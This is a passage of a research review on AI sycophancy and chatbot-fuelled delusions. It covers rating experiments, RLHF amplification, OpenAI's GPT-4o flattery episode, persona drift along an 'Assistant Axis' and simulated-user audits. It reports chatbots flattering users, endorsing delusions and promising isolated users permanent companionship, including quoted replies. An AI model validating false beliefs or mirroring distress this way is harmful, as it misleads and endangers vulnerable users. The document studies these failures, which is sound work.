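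In the model, informing the user very nearly works. But no real user can weigh each reply against the exact probability that a flatterer would have sent it, as the model's informed user does. Allan Brooks suspected that ChatGPT was hyping him up and carried on, as did Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. In other studies that Chandra and colleagues cite, some people who noticed the flattery became more sceptical, while others decided they liked it.

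*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on 2,610 people, ranging from a notice that they were talking to an AI to a warning that sycophantic AI can harm relationships and wellbeing. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot and reduced their dependence on it, but did not make them less susceptible to its influence.

Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That claim is too strong for the trusting user, who reasons perfectly from a false assumption. Many people could resist better because they are less trusting or too stubborn to be swayed by 12 headlines.

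### Guessing a rule with a chatbot's help

Batista and Griffiths (2026) present a similar theory in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* and test it on people. In their theory, the chatbot draws its examples from what the world would look like if the user's hypothesis were true, and the user takes them as independent evidence. They prove that even unbiased users each grow more certain, although the average belief across many users doesn't change. If 100 users are each 60 per cent confident that a claim is true, then after enough exchanges about 60 of them will be nearly certain that it is true and about 40 nearly certain that it is false, whatever the facts are.

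Their experiment adapts a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but most people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". Each of the 557 participants completed three rounds. In each round, they stated a guess, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct, and got another sequence from a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose the sequences.

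| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chosen by GPT-5.1 without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The unmodified chatbot produced nearly the same results as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Participants who saw random even numbers found the rule five times as often as those who talked to the unmodified chatbot. This is good evidence that a chatbot can keep people from finding the truth without telling them anything false. The planned comparison between sequences that fit the guess and those that contradicted it was less conclusive, because the difference between 8.4 and 14.1 per cent could easily have arisen by chance.

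People whose guesses the chatbot confirmed became only 5 to 10 points more confident. Most of the difference in confidence came from the other two groups, whose confidence fell. Batista and Griffiths say that sycophantic AI manufactures certainty, but the agreeable replies mainly protected a wrong guess from the evidence that would have undermined it. The size of the largest fall is a little uncertain, since 16.1 per cent of participants in the random group never gave a final rating, compared with 1.8 per cent of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

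A fifth group talked to a chatbot that was told to praise their thinking enthusiastically but not which sequences to show. In that group 11.8 per cent found the rule, no worse than with the unmodified chatbot. The groups are too small to say praise is harmless, but the result suggests the choice of evidence matters more than the warmth of the reply. If so, a chatbot could be kind about someone's feelings without misleading them, as long as it didn't pick its facts to match.

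*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found something similar with opinions, in an experiment where people discussed questions with four versions of a chatbot that differed in sycophancy. Participants' confidence rose slightly, by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the increase didn't differ significantly between versions. But confidence fell in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the objective version, compared with only 3.6 per cent of those with the ordinary chatbot. The evidence for that difference is borderline after correction for the number of tests.

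The typical participant spent about five minutes guessing a rule about even numbers, and nobody had much reason to care about the answer. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that deeply held beliefs could be harder to shift, or could be easier to shift if chatbots are more reluctant to contradict people on sensitive subjects. Neither experiment measured how upset or elated participants were.

### Why agreement has trouble explaining absurd beliefs

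In Chandra and colleagues' model, the people at risk are those who are undecided and have no other source of information; psychiatric history and careless thinking play no part. Chandra and colleagues estimate π for current chatbots at 50 to 70 per cent. If that were right and most people were as trusting as the simulated user, chatbots would be making about a third of their undecided users certain of falsehoods, which seems far too many. The estimate comes from a study in which models gave way to users in 58.2 per cent of cases, but according to Batista and Griffiths, they went from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7 per cent.

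The result also depends heavily on how likely the user thinks the falsehood is at the start. With π at 0.5 and no limit on the conversation's length, a trusting user who starts at 50 per cent has a 31 per cent chance of becoming certain of the falsehood. By the same calculation, the chance is about 0.3 per cent for a user who starts at 10 per cent, and roughly one in a million for one who starts at 1 per cent. A user who starts out sceptical mostly says sceptical things, and the chatbot agrees with those too.

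This is reassuring about most outlandish ideas, but people did come to believe that they could bend time or that they were Jesus. The model covers only one fixed question, so it can't represent a belief that grows. A person might move from "this is an interesting pattern in numbers" to "this is a new theory" to "this theory endangers the world", with each step fairly plausible to someone who had accepted the last. Somebody has to supply each new step. Some people may also respond to agreement differently from an ideal reasoner. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) extends Chandra and colleagues' mathematics to include users' own biases and their love of flattery.

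### The amplification-spiral hypothesis

In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) propose that chatbots help build delusions when three of their tendencies combine. They call the result an "amplification spiral", a phrase they take from people who have been through one.

The first tendency is linguistic alignment, or picking up the user's words and sentence structure. In 1,319 GPT-4o conversations that the paper cites, the chatbot adapted strongly to the user's first message, while users moved more gradually towards its way of writing. A chatbot can align with a user's language whether or not it agrees with them.

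Chatbots also make new material from the user's own ideas and history, which Augustin and colleagues call hyperpersonalised generation. Stein-Erik Soelberg asked ChatGPT to check a receipt from a Chinese restaurant for hidden messages, and it reportedly found references to his mother, his former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. A chatbot that only agreed could have said that the receipt looked suspicious, but ChatGPT added details that made sense only in light of his life. The model of pure agreement leaves out this step. Moore and colleagues also found chatbots extending users' ideas in the chat logs they studied.

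Sycophancy is the third tendency, and Augustin and colleagues think it may matter most. They complain that writers use the word for several different things, including emotional mirroring, and one of their examples shows why the difference matters. A man who was panicking because he thought his AI companion had vanished wrote to Google's Gemini in short, frantic sentences. Gemini, which usually sent him long replies, answered in short sentences too: "You have reached me. I am right here." The reply copied his style but was calm, and it validated his belief that there was somebody to reach.

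There is separate evidence for each tendency, but no study shows that they work together to produce delusions, and Augustin and colleagues call their account a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by building eight versions of a chatbot, one for every combination of the three tendencies switched on or off, and checking whether beliefs grow fastest when all three are on. They could sensibly begin with simulated users. The tendencies might be hard to separate, because the reply about the receipt, for example, is both personal and sycophantic.

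Augustin and colleagues distinguish two routes to harm to explain who is at risk, which the hypothesis leaves open. A chatbot can amplify an existing illness, which puts at risk people prone to psychosis, who tend to see intentions everywhere. It can also act as a catalyst in healthy people. In those cases, the researchers expect something closer to joining a cult or coming to believe a conspiracy theory, driven mostly by social influence and a lack of dissenting voices. They also list risk factors that others have suggested, including lost sleep, drug use, isolation, a family history of psychosis and a habit of treating the chatbot as a god.

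In a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, severe distortion of reality occurred in fewer than one in a thousand. It was more common in conversations about personal matters and relationships. Escalation was most strongly associated with users who were vulnerable or attached to the chatbot, which fits the view that agreement harms some people more than others.

### Stress and vulnerability

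Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, start with the patient, using the stress-vulnerability model that Zubin and Spring introduced in 1977. In this model, a person becomes psychotic when stress exceeds what they can cope with. Less stress is enough for someone with a strong predisposition, which may come from genes, early trauma or habits of thought.

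Hudon and Stip describe the chatbot as a new source of stress. It is available all night, and emotionally charged conversations keep users aroused and awake. Lost sleep and constant arousal make it harder to cope, and users see less of the people who might have contradicted them. Agreement also contributes by entrenching beliefs that therapy for psychosis would gently question. But on this account, even a chatbot that never endorsed anything false could harm a vulnerable person by keeping them talking all night.

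This explanation fits some of the cases better than agreement does. Ms. A had lost sleep before both of her episodes, but ChatGPT gave her much encouragement only before the first. The explanation also allows emotion a larger role. Hudon and Stip cite the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard's proposal that chatbots may help to cause or prolong mania by reinforcing a user's elevated mood and self-esteem, which would be a dangerous kind of emotional mirroring.

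The account predicts the greatest risk for people with earlier psychosis, schizotypal traits (a lasting tendency towards odd beliefs and perceptions), trauma or few social contacts, especially if they use chatbots alone at night. Most of these risk factors would also predict psychosis in people who had never used a chatbot, so finding them among patients wouldn't show that the chatbot contributed. Hudon and Stip suggest a better test, which is whether hours of use, especially at night, do more harm to vulnerable people than to others. Even then, researchers would have to rule out that the heavy use was itself a symptom.

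### Changes in how the world feels

Nielsen and Osler, who come from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies what experience is like, think that theories about false beliefs miss a deeper change. In their view, psychosis involves losing touch with a world that people ordinarily take for granted as shared with others, and strange beliefs grow out of that loss. So correcting someone's beliefs one by one might not address the main problem.

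Other people help us keep feeling that we share a world, because each has their own view of it and sometimes resists ours. A chatbot has no standpoint of its own, but talking to it can feel like talking to someone who has one. Nielsen and Osler argue that its constant affirmation can therefore gradually make a private way of seeing things feel normal and shared, which they call "existential drift". Some people would notice a growing tension between their world with the chatbot and the one outside, but others wouldn't, because the chatbot's company would hide the loneliness that is normally a sign of losing touch. Cults and conspiracy groups can have a similar effect, though their members still have one another for company.

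Nielsen and Osler expect little harm to most users, because the chatbot is one voice among many. They expect the most trouble for people whose connection to the shared world is already weakened by mental illness or isolation. They doubt that chatbots often make healthy people psychotic, because if they did, there would be far more cases among so many users.

Nielsen and Osler accept that their prediction about isolation overlaps with Hudon and Stip's, since both papers describe much the same retreat into a private world. They object to Hudon and Stip's term for it, "phenomenological autism", because it equates the retreat with a specific feature of schizophrenia. Existential drift needn't be an illness or involve any delusion.

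A count of delusional statements in the logs would miss a user who says nothing false but no longer finds other people's view of things quite real. A chatbot that stated only truths might not protect such a user either. Nielsen and Osler offer no measurements and describe parts of their account as speculative. Researchers could begin by asking heavy users every few weeks whether conversations with friends feel less real than conversations with the chatbot, and whether that feeling came before or after any unusual belief.

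## Why do assistants agree and match?

Chatbots side with users largely because of how developers train them. People tend to rate agreeable replies a little higher, and training can turn that preference into a strong tendency to agree. Long conversations strengthen this tendency because the model is continuing a text that already contains the user's strong feelings and its own earlier agreement. Companies also gain when users like a chatbot, though there is little direct evidence that they gain from emotional intensity itself.

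### How a slight preference grows

Preference training starts from many examples of people choosing between two replies. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analyses one such collection, from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers described each pair by 23 features and checked which ones predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. People also preferred truthful replies, other things being equal.

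*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports a weaker pattern in this collection and two others. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest gaps in validation often came where agreement was appropriate, so raters don't simply reward flattery.

Even a weak preference can have a large effect, however. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the steps from raters' comparisons to a biased reward, and from there to a model that agrees more than it did before training. In the usual method, the developer first fits a reward model, which gives every reply a score. The difference between two scores equals the log-odds that a rater would prefer the first reply to the second. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. At the optimum,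 the odds of producing reply A instead of reply B become:

new odds = old odds × e^((score of A − score of B) / β)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that raters prefer the agreeable reply 55 per cent of the time. The difference in scores is only 0.2. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by e², or about 7.4. A model that used to give the two replies equally often will give the agreeable one 88 per cent of the time. If β is 0.05, the figure is 98 per cent. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, but it still shifts the model toward agreeable replies.

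Ratings also reward truthful replies, but they can favor agreement over truth when the two conflict and the rater can't tell which reply is true. For example, a rater can check the capital of France, but not whether someone sent the sales figures late on purpose.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how this can go wrong in a product. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of OpenAI's two post-mortems, explains that several reward signals shape each new version of the model, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data.

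Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the primary signal puts a flattering reply 0.3 below a candid one, while users' thumbs ratings put it 0.5 above. If the primary signal has nine-tenths of the weight and thumbs ratings have the rest, the candid reply scores 0.22 higher overall. If the primary signal's share falls to six-tenths, the flattering reply scores 0.02 higher, and training starts to favour it.

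OpenAI says the resulting model flattered users and was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". This is an unusually plain admission that a training change affected how a chatbot handled users' feelings as well as their beliefs. But the post gives no examples or measurements, so we can't tell how often the model fuelled anger, or whether it expressed more anger than the user had.

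OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy before the launch. The new model generally did well on automated tests, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Safety tests focused on harm by malicious users. Researchers at the company were already studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but the checks before release didn't yet include that work. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who got the new model with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it.

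The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the new reward signal was also based on thumbs ratings. If people like being flattered, they will approve of a flattering model both in training and in the test. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it because users had responded well. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

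OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

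The faulty version was in full use for only a few days, which is too short to explain most of the reported cases. John Jacquez, for example, was in hospital seven months before the update, and ChatGPT was still endorsing his delusions after the rollback. OpenAI had restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, which already tended to agree with people.

### How often models side with users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Their 2025 preprint of the same title lists the models, which include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The tests ran from March to August 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

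The 49 per cent appears to be the average of three percentage-point gaps between the models and people (48, 51 and 47), one for each set of test messages, not a relative increase. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time and the models about 87 per cent, more than twice as often.

The second set consists of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human endorsement rate was zero by design. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. The third set consists of 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, including one from a writer who considered copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work. The models endorsed 47 per cent of these statements.

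These rates leave out replies that took no clear side. For a typical model, fewer than a third of the replies to advice questions counted, so the rates don't show that models endorse nearly everything people ask about. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they included the ambiguous replies. For the Reddit posts, they had the models give only a verdict, so the models couldn't acknowledge someone's feelings while disagreeing with them.

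Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test how endorsement affects users. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers instructed the model to treat the participants' actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The table shows the difference approval made, on scales from 1 to 7.

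| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repair here means apologising, doing something to improve matters or changing one's own behaviour. Participants who had received disapproval were also more likely to apologise or admit fault in letters to the other person: 75 per cent did so, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received approval.

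The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they knew more about them than a chatbot could. The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so the effects may have come from approval making people surer of themselves or from disapproval making them less sure. The second effect could be large, as it was in Batista and Griffiths' number-guessing experiment. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval.

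People still preferred the approving replies, rating them 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They also trusted the approving chatbot more and said they were more likely to return to it with similar questions. Many described it as objective or fair. If a model were trained on thumbs-up ratings from people like these, it would learn to approve of its users.

A friendlier tone made no significant difference to how right people felt they were or how willing they were to repair the conflict. This suggests that the harm comes from approval rather than warmth. However, training a model to sound warm can also change what it says.

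### Training a model to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama, to be warmer. They asked GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They then trained each model to imitate the rewritten replies and tested it on questions about general knowledge, common myths, conspiracy theories and medicine.

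The warm models made more mistakes on all four subjects, by an average of 7.4 percentage points, although the abstract gives a range of 10 to 30. The researchers also added a sentence about the user's feelings, a false belief, or both to some questions. In their example, a user who feels down says they think the earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model says how sorry it is and agrees.

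| Added to the question | Extra mistakes by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the chatbot or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

(The rows come from several statistical models, so small differences between them mean little.)

Sadness widened the gap between warm and original models by 60 per cent, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. This is evidence against the idea that warmth makes a model give way to any strong feeling, at least on questions of fact.

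Most of the warm models' extra mistakes came from a general loss of accuracy, and a smaller part came from sycophancy. The warm models made about 7 points more mistakes even when the user stated no belief to agree with. When the user stated a false belief, the gap grew by roughly 4 points.

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. All but the smallest of the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the warm models refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but this accounted for little of the difference. In the most important check, the researchers retrained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Error rates rose by at most 3 percentage points and fell by as much as 13, so retraining itself did not cause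 the warm models' extra errors.

Just instructing a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. No user had rated these replies, and the researchers had not rewarded agreement. One explanation they suggest is that people often tell white lies in their writing to spare each other's feelings, so a model that learns to write kindly also learns to tell some white lies.

I think the rewriting may also have contributed. The researchers counted validating language as part of warmth, along with empathy and informality. A model trained on thousands of validating replies may learn to validate people's beliefs as well as their feelings. The study therefore shows that developers can't count on a model to learn the difference between the two, not that kindness and accuracy are incompatible. Cheng and colleagues' finding about tone fits with this, because they changed the style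 while keeping the verdict the same.

### What a long conversation adds

All of this could affect the first reply in a conversation, but long conversations have further effects because the context keeps growing. If a company's standing instructions run to 500 words and a user exchanges 40 angry turns with the chatbot, at 300 words a turn, the instructions end up as only 4 per cent of the context. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that models pay less attention to their instructions as a conversation goes on, and that a character set by those instructions fades noticeably within a few turns.

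Du and colleagues describe studies in which a model first argues for its own view, then gives way when the user keeps pressing. The concession, like the model's other replies, then becomes part of the text it continues.

Stored memory can carry the same material into a new conversation. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it has no evidence of a general increase. The effect presumably depends on what the memory contains. A note that someone is vegetarian is unlikely to matter, but a note that they have discovered a new mathematics would make each new conversation start from that claim.

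### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues looked inside models for signs of persona drift, a gradual departure from the assistant character that developers train a model to keep. As a model generates a token, each layer of the network computes thousands of numbers called activations. These numbers define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a trait or character often corresponds to a direction in that space.

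They worked with Google's Gemma 2, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3, models whose internals are open to researchers. They found the axis in four steps.

1. They instructed each model to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, and had every character answer the same 240 questions under five different instructions.
2. They kept the replies that another model judged to be in character and averaged the activations, which gave a typical point for each character.
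3. They did the same for the model answering as itself.
4. They subtracted the average point for the characters from the point for the model as itself. The result is the Assistant Axis, a direction that runs from playing other characters towards being the ordinary assistant.

Any reply can then be placed on this axis. The axis also matches the main way the characters differ. In all three models, reviewers and consultants cluster near the assistant end, while ghosts, bards and similar figures are at the other end.

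Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis affects behaviour by shifting models' activations along it. Pushing a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to give itself a human life story or a new name. Pushing Llama and Gemma very far in that direction produced mystical, theatrical prose. Much of the language in the reported delusional spirals was also mystical, but nobody has measured where those replies fall on the axis.

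The axis may also matter for emotional mirroring. When Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis with personality traits instead of characters, "calm" and "methodical" were near the assistant end, and "mercurial" and "bitter" were at the other. A model that drifts away from the assistant end might therefore become less calm. The researchers didn't score whether the model's replies matched users' emotions, so this is only a guess.

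### Which conversations cause drift

To see when models drift, the researchers had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three models stayed close to the assistant end while helping with code or writing, but drifted a long way when the simulated user was working through emotional problems or questioning the model about its own nature. This happened whichever of three systems played the user.

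The user's latest message mattered most. Its content accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Each message therefore seems mostly to determine the model's current position rather than add to a cumulative shift. If so, a model drifts steadily because the user's messages become steadily more emotional, partly in response to the model's replies.

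This seems to conflict with Mehta and colleagues' estimate that the chatbot's own past replies matter most. But they measured endorsement of delusions, and a model could repeat a delusional claim while still sounding like an ordinary assistant. The analysis also doesn't show that the earlier text is unimportant, because messages within one conversation resemble each other and the latest one contains much of the same information as those before it.

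It does suggest that a change of subject can move a model back towards the assistant end. In one conversation, Qwen had agreed to play a broker who deals in inside information. Practical questions, such as how a hobby investor should do research, moved it back. After enough of these questions, it refused a request about fake passports in half the runs, although it had answered the earlier unethical questions every time.

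Drift doesn't always lead to harm. The angel and demon characters are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Across all characters, the further a model was from the assistant end, the more often it went on to answer a harmful question, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Replies close to the assistant end were very rarely harmful.

One of the longer examples closely resembles the reported cases. A simulated user came to believe that they were developing a new theory of AI sentience, and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen hedged at first, but by this point it had drifted and replied, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real". ChatGPT had told Ms. A almost the same thing. In another example, a user had decided never to speak to anyone else again, and Qwen promised to be with them forever.

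### Limiting the drift

Lu and colleagues' remedy, activation capping, stops a model from moving too far along the axis. At selected layers, it applies this rule to the activations *h* as the model processes each token:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

*v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, *h*·*v* is the current position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 7, nothing changes. If the position is 3, the rule adds 2 in the direction of the axis and changes nothing else in the activations. The best value of τ was close to the average position of the model's ordinary replies.

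Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent in tests on Qwen and Llama, with prompts that told the model to play a harmful character. Overall scores didn't fall on four tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. The researchers chose the layers and the value of τ by comparing many settings on these same tests, so the results may slightly overstate the method's benefits. They didn't test whether a capped model is worse at fiction or role-play, where the model is meant to leave the assistant character.

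When researchers replayed the worrying conversations with capping on, Qwen became more measured about AI consciousness and no longer encouraged the user's theory. With the isolated users, both models stayed supportive but suggested contact with other people. The replays reused the users' original messages, so they can't show how a person would have responded to the calmer replies. Someone who preferred Qwen's earlier replies might have argued or ended the conversation.

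These are a handful of staged conversations with models that were not among the most capable even when the paper appeared. They are still good evidence that drift helps cause harmful replies, because the replays changed only the model's activations.

### Does engagement reward intensity?

Du and colleagues point out that a human flatterer usually wants something, while a chatbot has no self-interest. But the company that runs the chatbot does have interests. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy because it encourages people to adopt chatbots and keep using them. Lawyers for some users, and several American states, accuse OpenAI of manipulating people's emotions to hold their attention.

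The best evidence for the milder claim is that participants in the experiments rated the approving chatbot's replies higher and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. OpenAI's own account also supports the critics. The company trained on users' approval, included usage patterns in its test results, and released a model because users liked it, even though some of its experts had doubts.

OpenAI describes the episode as an unintended mistake and says ChatGPT is meant to help people explore ideas and make decisions. It promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. That amounts to a denial that it wanted a sycophantic product, though OpenAI doesn't say in either post that engagement plays no part in its decisions. The quick rollback partly supports its account, because a company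 that cared only about short-term approval would have had less reason to withdraw a version that its test users liked. But by then the public complaints were also bad for business, so the rollback is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives.

There are other reasons to doubt that the pursuit of engagement explains most sycophancy. Anyone can download and run seven of the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested, and a developer earns nothing extra when someone chats longer with a downloaded copy. Ibrahim and colleagues' models became more agreeable without any measure of engagement. A subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee costs the company more the longer they talk, although the company may accept that cost to keep the subscriber.

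The evidence for the claim about intensity is weaker still. Cheng and colleagues varied whether the chatbot approved of people, not how strongly it expressed emotion. They also asked people whether they would come back but didn't check whether they did. When they varied the tone, the warmer version didn't make people significantly more inclined to return. The link Moore and colleagues found between romantic messages and longer conversations doesn't settle the question either.

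A company could still encourage emotional intensity without meaning to. It might choose a warm personality because customers like it, and training the assistant to be warm could also make it more likely to agree with users. The company's tests would then show that users were satisfied. To find out whether heated conversations also bring people back more often, researchers would need the company's usage data, broken down by how emotional the conversations were. OpenAI's two posts don't include these figures.

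## How do models behave in long simulated conversations?

In simulated conversations, chatbots' replies usually get worse when the user keeps pushing, but not always. When researchers gave five models the same long history of delusional chat, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Pro went along with the delusions more, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became more careful. None of the models in these tests was released in 2026. Most of the tests also use a language model as the user, so they are better evidence of how chatbots behave than of how people do.

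### How the tests work

As in the tests of Replika, one language model plays the user and talks to the chatbot under test. Another model, the judge, scores the chatbot's replies against written definitions. Researchers can repeat these conversations hundreds of times and try things that would be unethical to try on a patient.

The fullest example is SIM-VAIL, which Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) present in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. Its 30 simulated user profiles each combine one of five vulnerabilities with one of six intents. The vulnerabilities are depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which here means a strong fear of being abandoned. The user may want the chatbot to confirm a belief, approve something risky, give reassurance, become a constant companion, play down symptoms or glorify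 an extreme state. For example, the manic user who seeks companionship treats the chatbot as a "hype-partner" and invites it to share the excitement, which is almost a direct test of emotional mirroring.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all the users. Each profile talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for 810 conversations of at most 10 turns. Claude Opus 4.5 scored whole conversations and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored single turns, from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions of mental health risk, including sycophancy, reinforcing distorted beliefs, enabling risky actions and encouraging dependence. None of the 13 measures the emotional intensity of a reply, so the results are better evidence of how chatbots validate beliefs and plans than of how they match feelings. Most of the results below use one broad dimension, "concerning behavior".

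### Which users and chatbots had the worst conversations

Chatbots did worst with users who had psychosis or mania and best with those who had OCD. They gave the most concerning replies to users who glorified an extreme state, sought dependence or wanted help with something risky, and the least concerning to users who mainly wanted reassurance. Users with OCD usually got safe replies, except when they relied on the chatbot to calm every obsession or wanted help making their rituals more efficient.

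Weilnhammer and colleagues explain this with a "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop", in which a normally supportive habit reinforces the mechanism of a particular illness. For example, reassurance is kind to most people, but repeated reassurance can help sustain OCD. A chatbot could therefore do harm without becoming more emotional or saying anything false.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except at xAI. Claude's score calls for some caution because Anthropic's models also played the user and the judge. When GPT-5 took over both roles, Claude's score rose to 1.9. That is still low, but it isn't quite comparable with the other chatbots' scores, which came from the original user and judge.

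Based on a rough calculation from the reported test statistics, the choice of chatbot accounts for about 30 per cent of the variation in scores between conversations, and the user's vulnerability and intent account for about 33 per cent. Another 18 per cent comes from some chatbots handling certain users unusually well or badly, and the rest is variation between repeats of the same test. These shares depend on which chatbots and user profiles the researchers picked. Even so, they are evidence that a chatbot does more than reflect its user, because different chatbots treated the same kind of user very differently.

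As a control, the researchers simulated a psychologically healthy adult with the same six intents, and the chatbots' replies were significantly less concerning. They conclude that the risks are specific to vulnerable users. This follows partly from the study's design, since a healthy person who wants a belief confirmed is less likely to have a dangerous belief.

To check the judge, 27 doctors in Britain and America rated 375 of the exchanges. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49, while the ratings of two doctors who saw the same exchange correlated at 0.41. The judge was therefore about as reliable as a single doctor, but that is a low standard because the doctors often disagreed. Only ten doctors gave a specialty, and none of those was a psychiatrist. Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist, scored a third of the whole conversations and agreed with the judge more closely, but isn't an independent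 check on the study.

### Do replies get worse with every turn?

Across all 810 conversations, scores for concerning behaviour rose over the turns, most steeply for users with mania and psychosis. Weilnhammer and colleagues sorted the conversations into four groups according to how the scores changed:

- In low-risk conversations, the score hardly rose at all.
- In gradual escalation, it climbed turn by turn.
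- In early escalation, it jumped after the first turn and stayed high.
- In recovery, it rose and then fell.

The groups overlap a good deal. On a measure of separation where 1 is perfect, a four-group split scored 0.32 and a three-group split scored 0.31. The groups are best treated as a convenient description of a continuous range.

The overall rise is harder to interpret because the simulated users were adversarial. Claude had instructions to plan messages that stayed in character but were likely to make the chatbot fail, and some profiles told it to build up gradually, so later messages were probably harder to answer well than earlier ones. The judge also scored each exchange without seeing the ones before it. A high score at turn 8 may reflect an alarming message at that turn rather than a cumulative effect of the first seven turns on the chatbot.

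The simulated user could also end a conversation once it judged that the chatbot had failed, and this rule can make bad replies seem to become more common even if the chatbot doesn't get worse. For example, a chatbot might give a bad reply one time in ten at every turn. If the test stops at the first bad reply, the only bad reply in a stopped conversation is always the last. If the researchers then fill in the missing turns by repeating the last score, the share of conversations with a bad score climbs from 10 per cent at turn 1 to 65 per cent at turn 10.

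The team repeated the last score when sorting conversations into the four groups. They may have done the same when testing the overall rise, because that test has 7,289 degrees of freedom but the conversations had only 6,329 turns. A test can't have more degrees of freedom than observations, so this one must have included either repeated scores or turns added afterwards.

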